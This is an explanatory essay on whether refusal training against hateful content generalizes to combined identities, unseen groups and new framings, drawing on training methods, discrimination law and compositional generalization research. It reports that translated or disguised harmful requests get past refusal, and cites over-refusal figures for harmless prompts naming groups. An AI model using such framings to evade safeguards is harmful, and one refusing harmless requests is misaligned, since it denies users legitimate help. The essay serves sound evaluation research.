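# Does learned harm avoidance extend to combined identities, unseen groups and new framings?

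## What refusal training teaches and what it leaves out

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, and after that training alone it will continue almost any text, including hateful text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests it should decline. Some of these requests ask for content that attacks people for traits such as their religion, gender or nationality.

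Refusal training sets cover some groups and omit others, include few people described as belonging to two or more groups, and phrase harmful requests in a limited number of ways. A model that refuses every request resembling its training examples may still help with an attack on a group missing from them. A good score on familiar prompts doesn't rule this out. Checking for it requires a held-out test, which uses cases that the developer or researcher deliberately kept out of training.

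### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs each prompt with a target answer, then adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), slightly simplified, training minimizes the sum of −log p(next word | prompt, answer so far) over the words of the target answer. For a harmful prompt, the target is a refusal, which Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide into a stock statement that the assistant cannot help and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. The formula is the same for refusals as for other answers, so the model learns to refuse as it learns to answer a question about cooking, by associating features of the prompt with the answer that follows.

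*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that when refusals make up only about 5% of the training pairs, the model often answers about 95% of toxic prompts safely. The model therefore generalizes from a small sample, but an overall figure like this can't show whether it generalizes to combined identities, unseen groups or new framings.

Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, in which each prompt comes with two answers, one marked as better by an annotator. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Older methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers, which DPO does not need.

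The better of two answers may still be bad, though. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read answers that crowdworkers had picked as the more harmless in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, an early and widely used collection. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations of the harm. In 44.5%, the model had failed to understand or had produced nonsense, and the remaining 43.7% were harmful answers chosen over worse ones.

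Most companies don't publish their training data, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the full training process, including the data, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller "Think" model was trained on 2,268,468 supervised prompts, of which 89,642, about 4%, came from three safety collections. These collections mix harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the share of refusals is smaller than that, and attacks on groups are only one of the harms they cover. After this supervised training came DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

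Later training stages can undo some of the safety gained in the supervised stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised training reduced this to 8.9% for Think and 3.0% for Instruct. DPO then raised the rate in both models, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, to 7.6% and 3.9%. The training data may partly explain these results, since *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found samples in Olmo's data that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests.

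OpenAI has moved away from pure refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older practice as training a model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the prompt's apparent intent. In the paper's example, o3 refuses one request but fully answers another that seeks the same information in more technical language. From GPT-5 on, reinforcement learning multiplies a score for the answer's helpfulness by a score for its safety, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, however innocent the prompt looks. This should make wording matter less, but coverage remains a problem because someone still has to choose the training prompts.

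### Groups and wordings that the examples miss

Refusal data rarely label the group under attack. Some hate speech detection datasets do, and they give an idea of how uneven the coverage can be. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, one of the standard datasets, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances, while the ten least frequent together account for 2.7%.

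Refusal training examples also cover a limited range of wordings. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out that open safety data are mostly in English, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) adds that the datasets for less-resourced languages are sparser and less well verified. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful English prompts, but when Neuwinger and colleagues translated the prompts, it answered unsafely 13.7% of the time on average. Disguising a harmful request in English can produce even higher failure rates. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on plainly worded requests failed on 57.5% of disguised harmful ones, compared with 1.7% for the same model trained on both kinds. The model is old, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current systems, but the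 comparison isolates the effect of the training examples.

These omissions leave three kinds of gaps. If the examples include refusals to write jokes demeaning Muslims and jokes demeaning women, a joke demeaning Muslim women is a new combination of familiar groups. If the examples never mention the Druze, a small religious community of the Middle East, a demeaning joke about Druze people tests an unseen group. If the model has learned to decline direct requests for reasons why Canadians are lazy, a request for those reasons as lines for a character in a play has a familiar target and harm but a new framing.

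### Which of these is compositional generalization

Compositional generalization is responding correctly to new combinations of parts when training has covered each part. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give the example of an image model that has learned from yellow apples and green bananas and must now recognize a green apple. The idea has a long history in the study of language and mind, and the tests for it have become strict. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the condition in terms of primitives P (the parts), rules R for combining them, and combinations C:

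C_test ∩ C_train = ∅, while P_test ⊆ P_train and R_test ⊆ R_train.

No test combination may occur in training, but every part and every combining rule must.

The combined identity "Muslim women" can meet this condition because both parts are familiar and only their combination is new. However, the clause about rules requires the training data to contain some other combined identities, such as Sikh men, so that the model has an example of how two groups join to describe one target. Removing every combined identity from the data makes the test harder than the strict definition requires.

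The Druze fail the condition because a part is missing from training. Camposampiero and colleagues call this extrapolation, and across six image datasets, none of the models they trained generalized properly to attribute values absent from training. That result may not carry over to refusal. Their models had to output a label for a value they had never seen in training, whereas a refusing model can give the same answer whether a request targets the Druze or any other group. A language model has also very likely read about the Druze before refusal training begins, so they are "unseen" only in the sense that no refusal example targeted them.

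A new framing usually requires extrapolation as well, because a form of request that appears nowhere in the training data is a missing part. It would count as compositional if the model had learned the framing and the harm separately. For example, training data might contain refusals of requests for theft instructions written as stage dialogue, and refusals of plain requests to demean Canadians. Dialogue that demeans Canadians would then be a new pairing of a known framing with a known harm. The rule for combining them, that putting a harm into a play does not make it acceptable, would also have appeared in training. A study that reports success on "new framings" should therefore state whether the framing was entirely new or new only to that kind of harm.

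### Why nobody can list every case

The obvious remedy would be to train on everything. A modest list of groups is enough to show why that fails. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used 5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities, which makes 41 single groups. Taking one group from each of two attributes, and adding up the six possible pairs of attributes, gives

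25 + 50 + 105 + 50 + 105 + 210 = 545 pairs.

Combining three attributes gives 250 + 525 + 1,050 + 1,050 = 2,875 triples, and combining all four gives 5 × 5 × 10 × 21 = 5,250 combinations. With the single identities and pairs included, there are 8,711 possible targets, and all but 41 are combined identities. A few of them describe almost no one, but removing those would not change the order of magnitude.

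Khorramrouz and Levy wrote 800 prompt templates with a slot for the target. Filling every template with each of the 8,711 targets would produce almost 7 million prompts, and translating them into the 44 languages in Neuwinger and colleagues' training set would bring the total to more than 300 million. Adding a fifth attribute with only five values, such as a short list of disabilities, would raise the number of targets to 52,271.

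The list of groups was never complete. For *HarmProfile* (2026), researchers asked a language model to name 100 topics about hatred of protected groups that an earlier machine-generated list had missed. The model produced 100, covering groups such as Roma, Irish Travellers, Parsis and Druze. No list of framings could be complete, because anyone can invent another.

### A general notion or a list of names

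Training examples cannot cover every case, so how a model handles the rest depends heavily on what it learned from them. It may have learned a general notion of attacking people for who they are, which it applies to any target. Or it may have learned something closer to a list of protected names, so that it refuses when certain words appear in a prompt but not others. Developers clearly intend the general notion. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, records that an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had a rule against hateful content directed at "protected groups". The rule names no particular group, although the examples used in training have to name someone.

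Unseen groups give the clearest test of whether a model has learned a general notion of demeaning a group or only a list of group names. If the Druze are not on the list, a model that relies on it will comply with a request to demean them, while a model with the general notion will refuse. A model with a list will also refuse to demean "Muslim women" if "Muslim" is on it, so refusing that combination is not evidence of understanding. Combinations are more informative when their parts trigger few refusals on their own, as with Canadian men, because a list then predicts compliance and the general notion predicts refusal. Under a new framing, a model that relies on names should keep refusing as long as the name remains, but comply when a description replaces it. A model with the general notion should refuse even without the name, but may fail when the framing makes the attack hard to recognize.

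Tests also need harmless prompts, because without them a tester could mistake a useless model for a safe one. Declining a harmless request, for example because it names a group, is called over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that when a person said Judaism was their heritage and identity, Llama-3-8B, an older model from Meta, responded by refusing to say anything discriminatory. A filter that matched prompts against a list of group names would make the same mistake. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes six models trained on refusals alone, for five categories of harm. The models then refused 93–100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones.

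One experiment gives some support to both accounts. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the Helpful and Harmless data, then trained them afresh after deleting every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. GPT-2's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 61.2% to 49.2%, and the other two models' rates fell less. Most of what the models had learned evidently did not depend on examples that named groups. But the unsafe prompts covered many kinds of harm, so the remaining refusals may have had little to do with hatred. Refusals of harmless prompts suggest that the models had learned a list of identity terms. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of the harmless prompts that named African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older". Deleting the examples with identity terms lowered such refusals for nearly every group.

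The answers used in training also affect what a model learns to refuse. Kim and Kim kept the harmful prompts constant and changed only the answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones when the training answers gave the usual refusal statement followed by a rationale, and with 71% when they gave the rationale alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They argue that stock refusal phrases tie refusal to surface features of the prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to similar harmless cues in the training data. A model may well learn a fairly general concept of some harms and little more than the names of others.

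To find out whether a particular model has learned to recognize attacks or only a list of group names, it is best to work in a set order. The standard comes first, because a refusal rate for attacks on Druze women is neither good nor bad until it is compared with the rate for some other person or group. Predictions should come before the tests, since almost any pattern of refusals can look reasonable afterwards. The tests show where refusal fails, and diagnosis, which uses harmless prompts alongside the harmful ones, shows whether the model was reacting to the attack or to the name. It makes sense to choose new training only after these steps. If the model has learned only a list, adding the missing names will raise its test score but won't help with other groups that nobody thought to include.

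## Setting the standard with the law of compound discrimination

A claim of discrimination, like a refusal rate, needs something to compare with. Lawyers use a comparator, the person or group whose treatment shows whether the claimant fared worse. Statutes usually list protected attributes such as race, sex and religion separately, and for fifty years lawyers have argued about whether bans on race and sex discrimination together protect Black women. Courts have given several answers, and each implies a different standard for a model.

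### The layoffs at General Motors

In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors and their union over layoffs at the company's assembly plant in St. Louis. The union agreement required GM to lay off the most recently hired workers first. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. GM kept nearly all women off the assembly line until May 1970, citing state laws that limited women's hours and barred them from work near moving machinery. Some women made seats and upholstery in the plant's "cushion room", but none of them were Black. GM then hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs affected everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in production. Most of these facts come from the Eighth Circuit's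 appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

The women argued that the seniority rule perpetuated GM's earlier exclusion of Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 1976), Judge Wangelin refused to hear the claim as one of discrimination against Black women specifically. He had found no earlier decision that treated Black women as a protected class. He ruled that the plaintiffs could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both", because combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the statutes never intended.

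He considered the sex claim first. GM had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so he reasoned that the seniority rule could not be perpetuating their exclusion. He also relied on Missouri's restrictions on women's work and on a 1973 settlement between GM and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about hiring women. He dismissed as a bare assertion the plaintiffs' explanation that they hadn't applied earlier because they knew GM would discriminate against them. The sex claim therefore failed largely because of how GM had treated women who, except for one janitor, were not Black.

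The judge agreed that the women had stated a claim of race discrimination. But another suit, Mosley v. General Motors, already alleged race discrimination at the company's St. Louis facilities, so to save the courts' time he dismissed the women's race claim without prejudice and suggested that they join that case. Their lawyer had already objected that Mosley was purely about race and their case was not. The judge in Mosley refused to combine the two cases.

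Wangelin also worried about how many protected classes there could be. He saw no sign that Congress had meant to give Black women greater standing than a Black man, and he warned that new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box. He was right that the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does with Khorramrouz and Levy's list of groups.

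In 1977 the Eighth Circuit affirmed part of the lower court's 1976 decision and sent part of it back, for its own reasons. Two new Supreme Court rulings had protected genuine seniority systems even when they carried forward the effects of past discrimination, so the challenge to the layoff rule under the 1964 Act failed regardless of who brought it. The appeal judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning on race and sex. Their ruling makes the 1976 opinion much weaker authority than its fame suggests, though it falls well short of holding that Black women may sue as Black women.

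### Crenshaw's reply

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that the court had defined sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads. A person standing in the middle can be hit by cars from either road or from both at once, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which car caused the injury.

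She compared DeGraffenreid with two other cases. In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, the court doubted that a Black woman alleging discrimination against Black women could represent all the company's female employees. In Payne v. Travenol, the court did not let Black women represent Black men. Courts had thus refused to treat Black women as a separate class because they were too similar to other women and other Black people, while also finding them too different to represent either group.

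Part of her point is arithmetical, and it applies directly to refusal. If a test has 900 attacks on white women and 100 on Black women, and a model refuses 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, its overall refusal rate for attacks on women is 89.5%, which looks respectable. Wangelin also treated women as a single group when he counted GM's early hiring of women as evidence against the plaintiffs.

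Crenshaw also made a stronger claim that doesn't depend on averages. Black women sometimes face the discrimination white women face, sometimes the discrimination Black men face, and sometimes both together. At other times they face discrimination as Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. If she is right, measuring discrimination by race and by sex separately will miss some of it, however carefully it is done.

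### One "plus", then the individual

By the time Crenshaw wrote, another appeals court had rejected Wangelin's view. In Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980), a Black woman in Texas had lost a promotion to a Black man. The Fifth Circuit held that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. The statute bans discrimination based on "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the judges read "or" to cover any or all of these. They also built on "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer discriminates against some women but not others. In one such case, which the Supreme Court considered in 1971, a company refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers. The Fifth Circuit saw no reason why sex plus race should not support a claim if sex plus young children could.

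Judge v. Marsh (1986), a case against the US Army, limited these combined claims. The federal trial judge accepted the reasoning in Jefferies but feared that it would create a protected subgroup for every combination of traits. She therefore allowed only one "plus", so a claim could combine at most two traits. A Black woman could bring a claim based on race and sex, but a Black Muslim woman could not add religion to it. The limit keeps the number of protected classes down, but nothing about how people discriminate explains why it should be two traits.

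In Lam v. University of Hawaii (1994), Maivan Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent, claimed discrimination after applying to direct a law school programme. The trial court treated the school's favourable consideration of an Asian man and a white woman as evidence against her claim. The Ninth Circuit reversed, citing Crenshaw. The judges reasoned that Asian women face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not, so fair treatment of those two candidates could not settle whether the school had discriminated against her.

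A case about casino workers in Colorado raised a further difficulty, because American law covers age and sex discrimination under different statutes. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), women over forty alleged that a new owner had laid them off for being older women. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit accepted that such a claim is possible, drawing on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. *Bostock* emphasized that the sex discrimination statute protects individuals, so an employer who mistreats one woman cannot defend itself by showing that it treats women well as a group. An older woman at the casino could therefore win by showing that she would have kept her job had she been a man of the same age. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal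 of the workers' sex-plus-age claim of intentional discrimination but revived their other claims, including one that the layoffs had disproportionately affected older women.

Frappied gives the clearest answer to the question in DeGraffenreid. Protection for single attributes does extend to combinations, provided that the comparison changes one attribute and holds the others fixed. It fails when the court compares a Black woman with women in general. For refusal, this means running the same request against Muslim women and Muslim men, then against Muslim women and Christian women. (Matched groups of this kind can also supply a prediction for a combination that nobody has tested.)

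However, Weatherspoon (1996) argued in *Remedying Employment Discrimination Against African-American Males* that courts had accepted race-plus-sex claims from Black women but rejected or ignored the same theory when Black men relied on it. If he was right, judges who seemed to have adopted a general principle were in practice protecting only one combination of identities. Similarly, a model whose developer adds examples about Black women to the training set could learn to protect only that combination.

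Claimants can still lose when courts recognize their type of claim in principle. *Multiple Disadvantages* (Best, Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of American judicial opinions on employment discrimination covering 35 years. Plaintiffs who alleged discrimination on more than one basis were half as likely to win as those who alleged a single basis. Non-white women were also less likely to win than any other demographic group, whatever they claimed. Opinions are a skewed sample, since most disputes settle or end without one, and combined claims may have been weaker on average for reasons the researchers couldn't observe. Even so, the gap is large enough to be a reason not to treat a written rule as evidence of practice. Similarly, a model may comply with requests to attack many combined identities even if its developer's published policy covers all of them.

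### Britain and the European Union

Britain tried to settle the matter by statute. *Equality Act 2010, Section 14* (2010) prohibits treating someone less favourably because of a combination of two protected characteristics from this list: age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The comparator is a person who shares neither characteristic, so a Muslim woman would compare her treatment with that of a man who is not Muslim. She would not have to show religious discrimination or sex discrimination separately, which was the obstacle that defeated the women in St. Louis.

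The government gave its reasons in the Government Equalities Office's *Explaining the Equality Bill* (2009). Claimants had to bring a separate claim for each characteristic, which made a remedy "difficult, complicated and sometimes impossible" to obtain. In Bahl v. Law Society (2004), for example, an employment tribunal compared an Asian woman with a white man and found that she had suffered discrimination. The Court of Appeal agreed that this was an error, because the tribunal had not identified which evidence supported discrimination by race and which by sex. The gap in the law may be narrower than this suggests. *Dual discrimination*, an article by the London law firm Edwin Coe, points out that under existing law a characteristic need only be an "effective cause" of the treatment, not the sole or main one, so a claim on more than one characteristic can succeed.

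No government has brought section 14 into force. In April 2025, the Labour government still intended to do so, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *call for evidence on equality law changes* (2025). A draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill was supposed to follow. In March 2026, the equalities minister, Malhotra (2026), told Parliament that the government was publishing sample clauses on ethnicity and disability pay reporting instead of the draft bill. Full Fact reported in May, in *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026), that ministers had introduced no bill and that the dual discrimination provision was still not in force. The government consulted on equal pay in July and published its response to the wider consultation on October 29, 2026. In the summary on its page *Equality law call for evidence*, the government promises guidance on how the law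 protects people against combined discrimination. It also commits to bringing into force the Act's duty on public bodies concerning socio-economic disadvantage, but not section 14.

In Parris v. Trinity College Dublin (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached nearly the opposite result from section 14. David Parris was a lecturer whose pension scheme would pay a surviving partner only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. He had lived with his male partner for decades, but he was 64 when Irish law first recognized civil partnerships. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because a heterosexual member who married after 60 would also lose the benefit, and it found no discrimination by age. It then held that a combination of grounds cannot amount to discrimination if neither ground does so alone. Advocate General Kokott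 had advised the court to hold the opposite.

The matched comparison from Frappied would probably have helped Parris. A heterosexual man of the same age could have married before 60 and secured the pension, but Parris could not. The court instead compared him with a heterosexual man who had married after 60, and left member states to decide whether and when to recognize same-sex partnerships.

### Three kinds of discrimination, three criteria for refusal

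Writers on discrimination use the terms "additive", "compound" and "intersectional" in overlapping ways. The definitions below are the most useful for judging a model.

Additive discrimination involves two or more separable grounds, each unlawful on its own. The Government Equalities Office gives the example of Burton and Rhule v. De Vere Hotels, a 1990s case in which an entertainer subjected two hotel workers to racial and sexual abuse. If the hotel had been liable for his conduct, the workers would have won on race and probably on sex, so they did not need a combined claim.

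In compound discrimination, the grounds reinforce each other and leave people with both traits worse off than people with either trait alone. GM's plant before 1970 is close to a pure case. GM kept nearly all women off the assembly line and hired no Black women for the room where women did work, so it excluded Black women almost totally.

Intersectional discrimination targets a combination of identities, or affects people with that combination in a way that has no counterpart for the separate groups. The stereotypes of Asian women that Lam describes are one example. Weatherspoon describes another, the case of Bradley, a Black delivery driver whom Domino's dismissed because he would not shave. After six years of litigation, a federal court accepted that the ban on beards disproportionately affected Black men, many of whom have a skin condition that makes shaving painful. Such a ban has little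 effect on women of any race and affects white men much less than Black men.

Each definition leads to a standard for refusal, with its own comparator.

| Kind of discrimination | Pass criterion | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Floor: the model refuses attacks on the combination at least as often as attacks on its better-protected part | Each part named alone, such as Muslims and women |
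| Compound | Parity: the model refuses attacks on the combination as often as the same attacks on any other target | Every other target, including people who share neither trait |
| Intersectional | Specific harm: the model refuses attacks that make sense only against the combination | Equally serious attacks on other targets |

If r is the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, and A and B are the two groups, the floor criterion is

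r(A and B) ≥ max(r(A), r(B)).

The floor criterion is based on the principle that a second ground of protection should never weaken the first. Suppose that a model refuses 92% of attacks on Muslims, 74% of attacks on women and 85% of attacks on Muslim women. The last figure fails the criterion by seven points, because the model refuses attacks on Muslims less often when the word "women" is added. It is still above the average of the other two, 83%, so a developer might report it as a success.

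The floor is a low standard when both parts have little protection. A model that refuses 40% of attacks on Canadians, 35% on men and 42% on Canadian men meets it, even if it refuses 95% of the same attacks on anyone else. This model fails parity, which compares Canadian men with all other targets. A model with perfect parity also meets the floor for every combination, so parity is strictly more demanding. Measured rates are rarely exactly equal, so a tester has to choose a tolerance before seeing the results.

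Neither the floor nor parity covers an attack that works against only one combination. Fill-in-the-blank templates, such as those used by Khorramrouz and Levy, work for a request to call a group lazy. But if the request relies on a stereotype about Asian women, substituting "Canadian men" may make it no longer recognizably insulting, and a model that then complies has done nothing wrong. The specific-harm criterion therefore needs attacks written separately for each combination, ideally with help from people who know the stereotype, and a judgement about which attacks are equally serious. That judgement is hard to make reliably, which makes this criterion the weakest of the three as a measurement, although it is the only one that addresses Crenshaw's stronger claim.

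### Where the analogy holds

In an employment case, the employer harms the claimant, who knows about it and can sue. But when a user asks a model for a joke demeaning Muslim women, the women are third parties who will probably never learn of the exchange. The user is in roughly the employer's position, and the model resembles an assistant the employer has asked to help. Section 112 of Britain's Equality Act forbids knowingly helping someone else to discriminate. However, the target of a successful attack is unlikely to trace it to a gap in the model's training, so the gap will persist until somebody tests for it.

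The analogy with employment is much closer for over-refusal. If a model declines to help a Muslim woman write about her own life because her request names her religion and sex, it treats her less favourably than it would another user, which puts her in the claimant's position. Comparators also carry over almost unchanged, because a tester can send the same harmless request about Muslim women and about Christian men and see which one the model declines.

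For attacks, harassment may be a better legal model than unequal treatment at work. The Government Equalities Office explains that a harassment claimant has to show unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, but not that anyone else was treated better. Its examples include mother-in-law jokes and disparaging comments about female drivers, which are much closer than a layoff to what users ask models to write. It also argued that harassment needed no special rule for combined characteristics, because abuse aimed at a Black woman will usually relate to both her race and her sex. By this standard, a demeaning joke about Black women is objectionable whether or not the model would write one about Black men.

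Treating everyone equally badly can satisfy a purely comparative standard. In the 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid integrating them, and in Palmer v. Thompson (1971) the Supreme Court found no violation because the closure applied to Black and white residents alike. Similarly, a model that complies with every attack on every group meets both the floor and parity criteria, because its refusal rate is zero for all of them. Both criteria therefore need a minimum refusal rate as well as the usual harmless prompts.

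Testers of models have a large advantage over courts because they can change one word in a request and send it again, as often as needed. Section 14 refers to how an employer "would treat" someone else, which a tribunal has to guess from limited evidence. The women in St. Louis could point to population statistics and hiring figures, but nobody could rerun the plant's history with white women or Black men in their place. Testing a model mostly avoids the difficulty of separating the effects of race and sex, which did so much damage in Bahl. Intent also matters less, because a gap in refusal rates on matched requests leaves some groups less protected than others, whether or not it makes sense to attribute motives to a model.

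### Should the target matter at all?

Under a rival standard, whether a model refuses a request should depend only on what it is asked to write and how harmful that would be, regardless of the target. It should refuse a demeaning joke about Canadian men exactly when it would refuse the same joke about Black women. This standard's attractions are that it needs no list of protected groups, so it covers the Druze even if nobody thought of them, and that it doesn't require developers to rank groups by how much protection they deserve. American employment law is similarly symmetrical. In McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act protects white workers from race discrimination on the same terms as Black workers.

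The objection is that identical words can do different amounts of harm. The false claim that a group poisons wells is absurd when made about Canadians, but for centuries people used it to justify killing Jews. A defender of the content standard can reply that this history is part of the content, so the two requests were never the same. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the standard much less simple, since assessing the content now requires a good deal of knowledge about the target. The dispute then depends on what "content" means. The standard amounts to parity on fill-in-the-blank requests if "content" means the words, but is very close to the specific-harm criterion if it means the harm they are likely to do.

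For testing refusal, it seems best to use both readings, each where it fits. Parity is a fair demand for generic insults, where changing the target changes little else. Where history or stereotype makes an attack worse for one target, a higher refusal rate for that target is not a fault. Some developers may also choose to protect listed groups more strongly than others, as the older "protected groups" rule in OpenAI's Model Spec did as worded. Developers who claim parity should then state which targets the claim covers, because a model can treat religions equally and still freely write attacks on nationalities.

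### The case for a limit on categories

The Government Equalities Office offered a reasonable version of Wangelin's concern about endless classes when it defended limiting combined claims to two characteristics. It argued that each additional characteristic makes it less likely that the exact combination explains the treatment. A disabled Black woman who loses a job, it said, has probably suffered because of one or two of her characteristics, not all three. It added that pairs would cover 90% of intersectional cases. It also worried that extending combined claims to indirect discrimination (neutral rules with unequal effects) would require employers to check their practices against all 21 possible pairs of the seven characteristics.

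The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the people who took discrimination problems on more than one ground to Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, 90% had two grounds and 10% had more. This counts the grounds that clients presented, but gives little indication of whether those grounds were inseparable. Krishnan and Plowden Roberts (2025), in *Why it is time to implement Section 14 of the Equality Act*, report a later survey of 646 frontline health and care workers in which 68% had experienced or observed two or more types of inequality and 43% reported three or more. On those numbers, pairs alone would account for well under half of the multiple cases, rather than 90%. The survey didn't ask whether several traits had caused a single act, so it can't show how common three-way discrimination is either, but it does make a limit of two grounds look arbitrary.

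Much of the legal worry about the number of protected classes also comes from counting groups instead of pairs of attributes. Section 14 would cover 21 pairs, and each pair covers every group within it, so a claim by a Druze woman needs no new class. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, because the court only compares the person who sues with a suitable comparator. Bostock's focus on individuals also makes such a list unnecessary. A standard for refusal can likewise cover every combination in a single sentence.

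Testing is different because a tester has to choose particular groups and pay for each prompt. Checking all 545 pairs from Khorramrouz and Levy's list with a conventional 5% significance test would produce about 27 false alarms even if the model treated every pair identically. Testing triples and quadruples would add hundreds more, and many of those combinations describe so few people that it would be hard to find anyone able to say which attacks are specific to them. These are good reasons to limit how many combinations a tester measures and reports on individually, but they don't justify limiting which combinations the standard covers. A court that stops at two characteristics leaves some claimants without a combined claim, whereas a tester who measures mostly pairs can still draw a random sample of the larger combinations and hold the model to the same criteria on all of them.

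## Predicting which combinations a model will handle

Testers can also use the comparison in Frappied, which changes one attribute and holds the others fixed, to predict how a model will respond to an untested combination. A tester who knows how often a model refuses attacks on Black men, white men and white women can predict how often it will refuse attacks on Black women. This prediction assumes that each part of an identity contributes separately to the response. Researchers have studied when neural networks behave this way, mostly using images and artificial languages, and their results also suggest where the assumption should fail.

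### The older argument about new combinations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for human thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property called systematicity. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts that can change places, as words do in a sentence. They argued that the networks of the time had no such parts and learned only which things tend to occur together.

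They considered fixing this by having a network represent "John loves Mary" with one feature for John as subject and another for Mary as object. But if the network must also represent that Bill hates Sally, the same features could mean that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A separate feature for each whole combination would remove the ambiguity, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences in the language. A model that needed a separate feature for every combined identity would have the same problem.

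Nearly thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni addressed the dispute experimentally in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). They introduced SCAN, a miniature language of more than 20,000 navigation commands. A network reads a command and must produce the matching actions, so "jump twice and run" should give JUMP JUMP RUN. All the commands are built from four verbs and a few modifiers, which makes it easy to keep particular combinations out of training.

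*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) describes two ways of dividing the commands. In the random split, 80% of them go into training and the rest into the test, so every test command is new but resembles many training commands. In the jump split, training includes "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test consists of all the longer commands that contain it. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) describes another split, in which "around" and "right" never occur together in training. Baroni's review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), reports that recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, averaged 100% on the random split and 12.5% on the jump split.

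These scores are now out of date. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) point out in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that SCAN and similar tests suit models trained from scratch, whereas a large language model has probably seen such commands in pretraining. The design is still useful, because refusal training can easily reproduce the jump split by accident. A dataset might contain attacks on Sikh men, Jewish women and many other combinations, but mention the Druze only on their own. A test on Druze women would then resemble a test on "jump twice". Testers who draw prompts at random from the same collection as the training prompts are using the easy split, and a model can score 100% on it but still fail on the jump split.

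### Why the last term goes missing

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain this mathematically for a simple class of networks called kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of numbers, called its representation, and learns only how much weight to give each number when adding them up. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two representations depends only on how many parts the inputs share. Under this assumption, "Muslim woman" is equally similar to "Muslim man" and "Christian woman".

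Take an input with two parts, z1 and z2, such as a religion and a gender. For any pair in the training data, the model's response has the form

f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2).

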